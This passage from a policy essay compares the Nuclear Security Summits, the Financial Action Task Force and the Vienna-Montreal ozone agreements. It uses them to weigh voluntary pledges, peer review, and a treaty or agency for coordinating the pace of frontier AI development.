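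Too much enforcement might even reduce cooperation. Scott and Stephan, in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, point to some evidence from private contracts that outside coercion can crowd out cooperation the parties would have maintained on their own. Judith Goldstein and Lisa Martin, also in Simmons and Steinberg, argue that the weakly legalised trade system before 1995 was enough for widespread liberalisation, and that more legalisation can have harmful effects on domestic politics. They read the trade history differently from Downs and colleagues, but both readings could be partly right if the early tariff cuts needed little enforcement and the later, deeper ones needed more.

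Non-binding agreements (soft law) can also hinder binding ones (hard law). *Hard Vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) says the two can work against each other, as well as substitute for or complement each other. For example, a company that has signed a voluntary pledge can tell legislators that a law is unnecessary. This is the most plausible way for the sceptics' fourth step to come true.

### Three comparisons

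| | Nuclear Security Summits | Financial Action Task Force | Ozone agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 2010 to 2016 | Since 1989 | Vienna 1985, Montreal 1987 |
| Legal form | Political pledges | Non-binding recommendations | Treaties |
| Who checks | Each government reports on itself | Experts from other countries | Parties send data to a secretariat |
| What can follow a breach | Embarrassment at the next summit | Public listing | Help, warnings or loss of treaty privileges |

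### The Nuclear Security Summits

President Barack Obama called the first Nuclear Security Summit to keep terrorists from obtaining highly enriched uranium or plutonium. As at the AI summits, leaders agreed on cautious joint texts, but governments also brought specific pledges of their own, known as "house gifts", and reported on them at the next summit. From 2012, groups of countries added joint pledges called "gift baskets".

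The early results of the nuclear security summits were good. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Keeping tabs on nuclear security commitments* reports that 29 of the 47 countries at the 2010 summit made pledges and had fulfilled about 60% of them within a year. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance* counts 67 measures pledged by 30 countries, about 80% of them completed before the 2012 summit. By the end of the series, 53 countries had made more than 935 commitments, according to *The Nuclear Security Summits* (Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly, 2018), but this total includes commitments whether or not they were fulfilled.

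Some of the pledges were easy to meet, such as holding a training course. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Security Summits* asked whether the method was mainly useful for picking "low-hanging fruit". Other pledges required physical work that outsiders could confirm. Ukraine had removed all its highly enriched uranium by the 2012 summit, and at least eight participating countries eliminated their stocks of weapons-usable material during the summit series.

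It is harder to tell how much of this would have happened anyway. American programmes had been helping other countries secure and remove such material since the 1990s. Kutchesfahani and colleagues write that the number of countries with it had fallen from more than 50 to 22 by 2018, but they do not date the higher figure, so the whole drop cannot be credited to the summits.

The evidence on treaties is stronger. Ratifications of an amendment on protecting nuclear material rose fivefold between 2009 and 2016, enough to bring it into force. In 2018, 47 of the 53 summit countries had joined it, compared with 116 of the 156 parties to the original treaty. The countries that Obama invited may already have been keener to ratify, but their leaders urged one another to do so, and many had pledged to. The summits helped to produce binding law rather than replacing it.

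The pressure to keep promises lasted only as long as the summits. Laura Holgate, who had been the chief American negotiator, wrote in the same report that working-level officials "often seem to have forgotten about the pledges their leaders made". Her admission carries weight because she had good reason to defend the summits. Governments mostly did not continue the custom of bringing pledges to the ministerial meetings that followed at the International Atomic Energy Agency.

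Important holders of nuclear material could also stay out. The summits did not cover military stocks, which make up most of the world's weapons-usable material, and Russia did not attend in 2016. After the 2014 summit, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation noted that many countries with large amounts of material had not joined key joint pledges. In 2016, though, China and India joined one of the most demanding pledges, to put the agency's security guidance into national rules.

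AI is a harder case than nuclear security. A government can finish removing uranium from a research reactor and usually gives up little of commercial value by doing so, but frontier models belong mostly to private companies, which earn money from them and keep making new ones. Governments at an AI summit could still easily copy the house gift, which would give each of them a promise of its own to report on.

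### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), founded by the G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other countries, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its 40 recommendations are not legally binding, but the Norwegian anti-corruption research centre U4 (2015) found that members and non-members had extensively copied them into their laws. The EU had also turned them into binding directives.

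Unlike most AI forums, FATF has a procedure for checking whether countries comply. Experts from other countries examine a country's laws, visit it and publish a report on how well it complies. The Institute for Financial Integrity (2026) says a review takes more than a year. A country with poor ratings on 20 or more recommendations may go before a special review group, according to U4, and can end up on a public "grey" or "black" list.

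FATF's first attempt at listing countries was crude. White & Case's *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing* dates the first list to June 2000 and puts 13 countries on it. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2024), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, count 16, with eight more added the following year. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund strongly criticised the process, and members suspended it after removing the last countries from the list in 2006. Case-Ruchala and Nance describe the results as a mix of compliance, partial compliance and continued non-compliance. In 2007, members started a new process that based the lists on the country reviews.

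Listing may work through banks. If foreign banks move business away from a listed country, its own banks have a reason to press for reform. Julia Morse, whose book *The Bankers' Blacklist* is the subject of an article in Lawfare, calls this "unofficial market enforcement". *Do Warnings Change Behavior*, a paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, describes earlier evidence that listing does financial damage as mixed and sometimes weak. The effect is hard to measure partly because banks may react during the review, before the country is listed. Governments may also change their laws because they fear the damage, even if it would have been small.

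FATF is the best counterexample to the second premise, since breaching its voluntary standards can have consequences. It also weakens the third, because countries outside FATF can't easily escape its reviews or the international banking system. But its success in changing laws does not prove it has reduced money laundering.

Copying FATF for AI would be politically difficult. FATF's founders were mostly rich countries with large financial centres, and its first lists named countries outside the group. For frontier AI, the first countries to review would be the United States and China. The United States could block its own listing in GPAI, and China is not a member. AI customers also have less reason than banks to react to a listing, because a bank that handles dirty money risks a fine, while a business that uses a cheap model from a listed country may risk nothing.

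Reviewing companies might work better. Government buyers, insurers and cloud providers could then refuse to deal with a developer that got a poor review. Reviewers would need standards precise enough to rate companies against, and governments have not yet agreed on any. As a modest start, experts from several countries could check a sample of the reports that developers send to the OECD under the Hiroshima Process.

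### From Vienna to Montreal

In March 1985, governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. They promised to cooperate on research and share information, but set no limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in refrigerators and aerosols that were damaging the ozone layer. Two months later, British scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica. In September 1987, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. They later agreed to phase these chemicals out, and the ozone layer has begun to recover.

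People often cite this as proof that weak agreements grow into strong ones, and it is, but the Vienna Convention was already a treaty. It required its parties to hold regular conferences and set out how they could add protocols. When the science became alarming, they already knew where to meet and who could propose a limit. The AI summits had no such procedure for the thresholds planned at Seoul.

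Downs and colleagues pointed out that most of the cuts in CFC emissions came before governments ratified the Montreal Protocol, and they cited two studies that found the protocol had changed little. One described it as perhaps "more symbolic than a true instance of a cooperative equilibrium". On this reading, the protocol, the most famous success in environmental diplomacy, is an example of the sceptics' first premise.

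That doubt is fair for the protocol's first years but weaker for what followed. Governments moved from a partial cut to a phase-out and set up a fund to help poorer countries comply. The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it, and every UN member state eventually joined. The deeper agreement therefore had both incentives and penalties, which is consistent with the wider theory of Downs and colleagues.

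CFCs were easier to regulate than frontier AI in several ways. Few companies made them, and the large producers expected to sell the substitutes. Governments could set a limit in tonnes, and scientists could measure the damage. A model's danger has no agreed unit, and a developer that gives up a powerful capability has no obvious substitute to sell. The AI break-ins of 2026 alarmed governments somewhat as the ozone hole had, but governments have not yet set a limit on AI.

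### Whether to seek a treaty or an agency

The Call for Control proposes exploring a new institution, but campaigners for binding rules, such as those behind the red-lines appeal, want more. More than 60 civil society organisations and experts have called for a global moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*.

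Some of the best support for their case comes from employees of frontier developers, more than 1,200 of whom signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories believe that companies are close to automating AI research and that capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They write that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools to coordinate do not exist.

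If the signatories are right, frontier AI resembles the tariff example. Everyone might prefer to go more slowly together, but each gains by going faster than the rest. Voluntary promises are least reliable in that situation, and an agreement with inspection and penalties would add the most. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace, so that governments and companies could slow down if they had to, but they did not ask for a treaty or a pause.

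Finlay instead argues for a universal process on grounds of legitimacy. She contrasts the UN's scientific panel with the G7 meeting of June 2026, where heads of state sat with technology executives while "the rest of the world" looked on. She argues that no other body has the UN's reach. But she also compares AI policy today to regulating road safety without agreed speed limits, crash tests or even a definition of a car. This lack of agreed standards is a reason to build shared measurements first, and suggests that a detailed treaty would be hard to write now.

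Coordination among willing states can start without waiting for the most reluctant government. The Council on Foreign Relations defended this approach in nuclear security, arguing that letting each state contribute what it could was more promising than "seeking the lowest common denominator". Emmanuel Macron's hope that other countries will follow European rules depends on similar reasoning. The Decoder reports that John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, would go further and have AI laboratories voluntarily design coordination mechanisms before the US government steps in.

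A coalition of cautious governments may slow down only its own members. It has a better chance of influencing outsiders if it controls something they need, as FATF's members control access to banking. For AI, this could be access to a large market such as the EU's, although market rules are less able to constrain models that developers use only internally.

Others think international control could do harm. Vice President Vance warned in Paris about excessive regulation, and some who signed the July statement also have doubts. Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and thought it might do more harm than good. OpenAI's Joshua Achiam did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become sprawling or excessive.

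These are serious objections to a powerful agency with badly chosen limits. If governments set the wrong threshold in a treaty, they might need years to change it, and a rule that only honest developers followed would let dishonest ones take the lead. The objections are weaker when applied to preparing. Sawyer signed because he thought a planned approach was better than a panicked response to a crisis.

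Much of the dispute depends on whether governments could detect cheating. Without reliable ways to check what developers are training and testing, a binding limit would be hard to enforce, and the United States and China would have little reason to trust each other. Before settling the legal form, governments could agree on what to measure and let outsiders test the methods. A framework treaty on the Vienna model, with regular meetings, reporting duties and a procedure for adding limits later, would commit them to less than an agency with inspectors would. The US Senate would still have to consent to it, and a treaty without the United States or China would leave out most of the companies it was meant to restrain.
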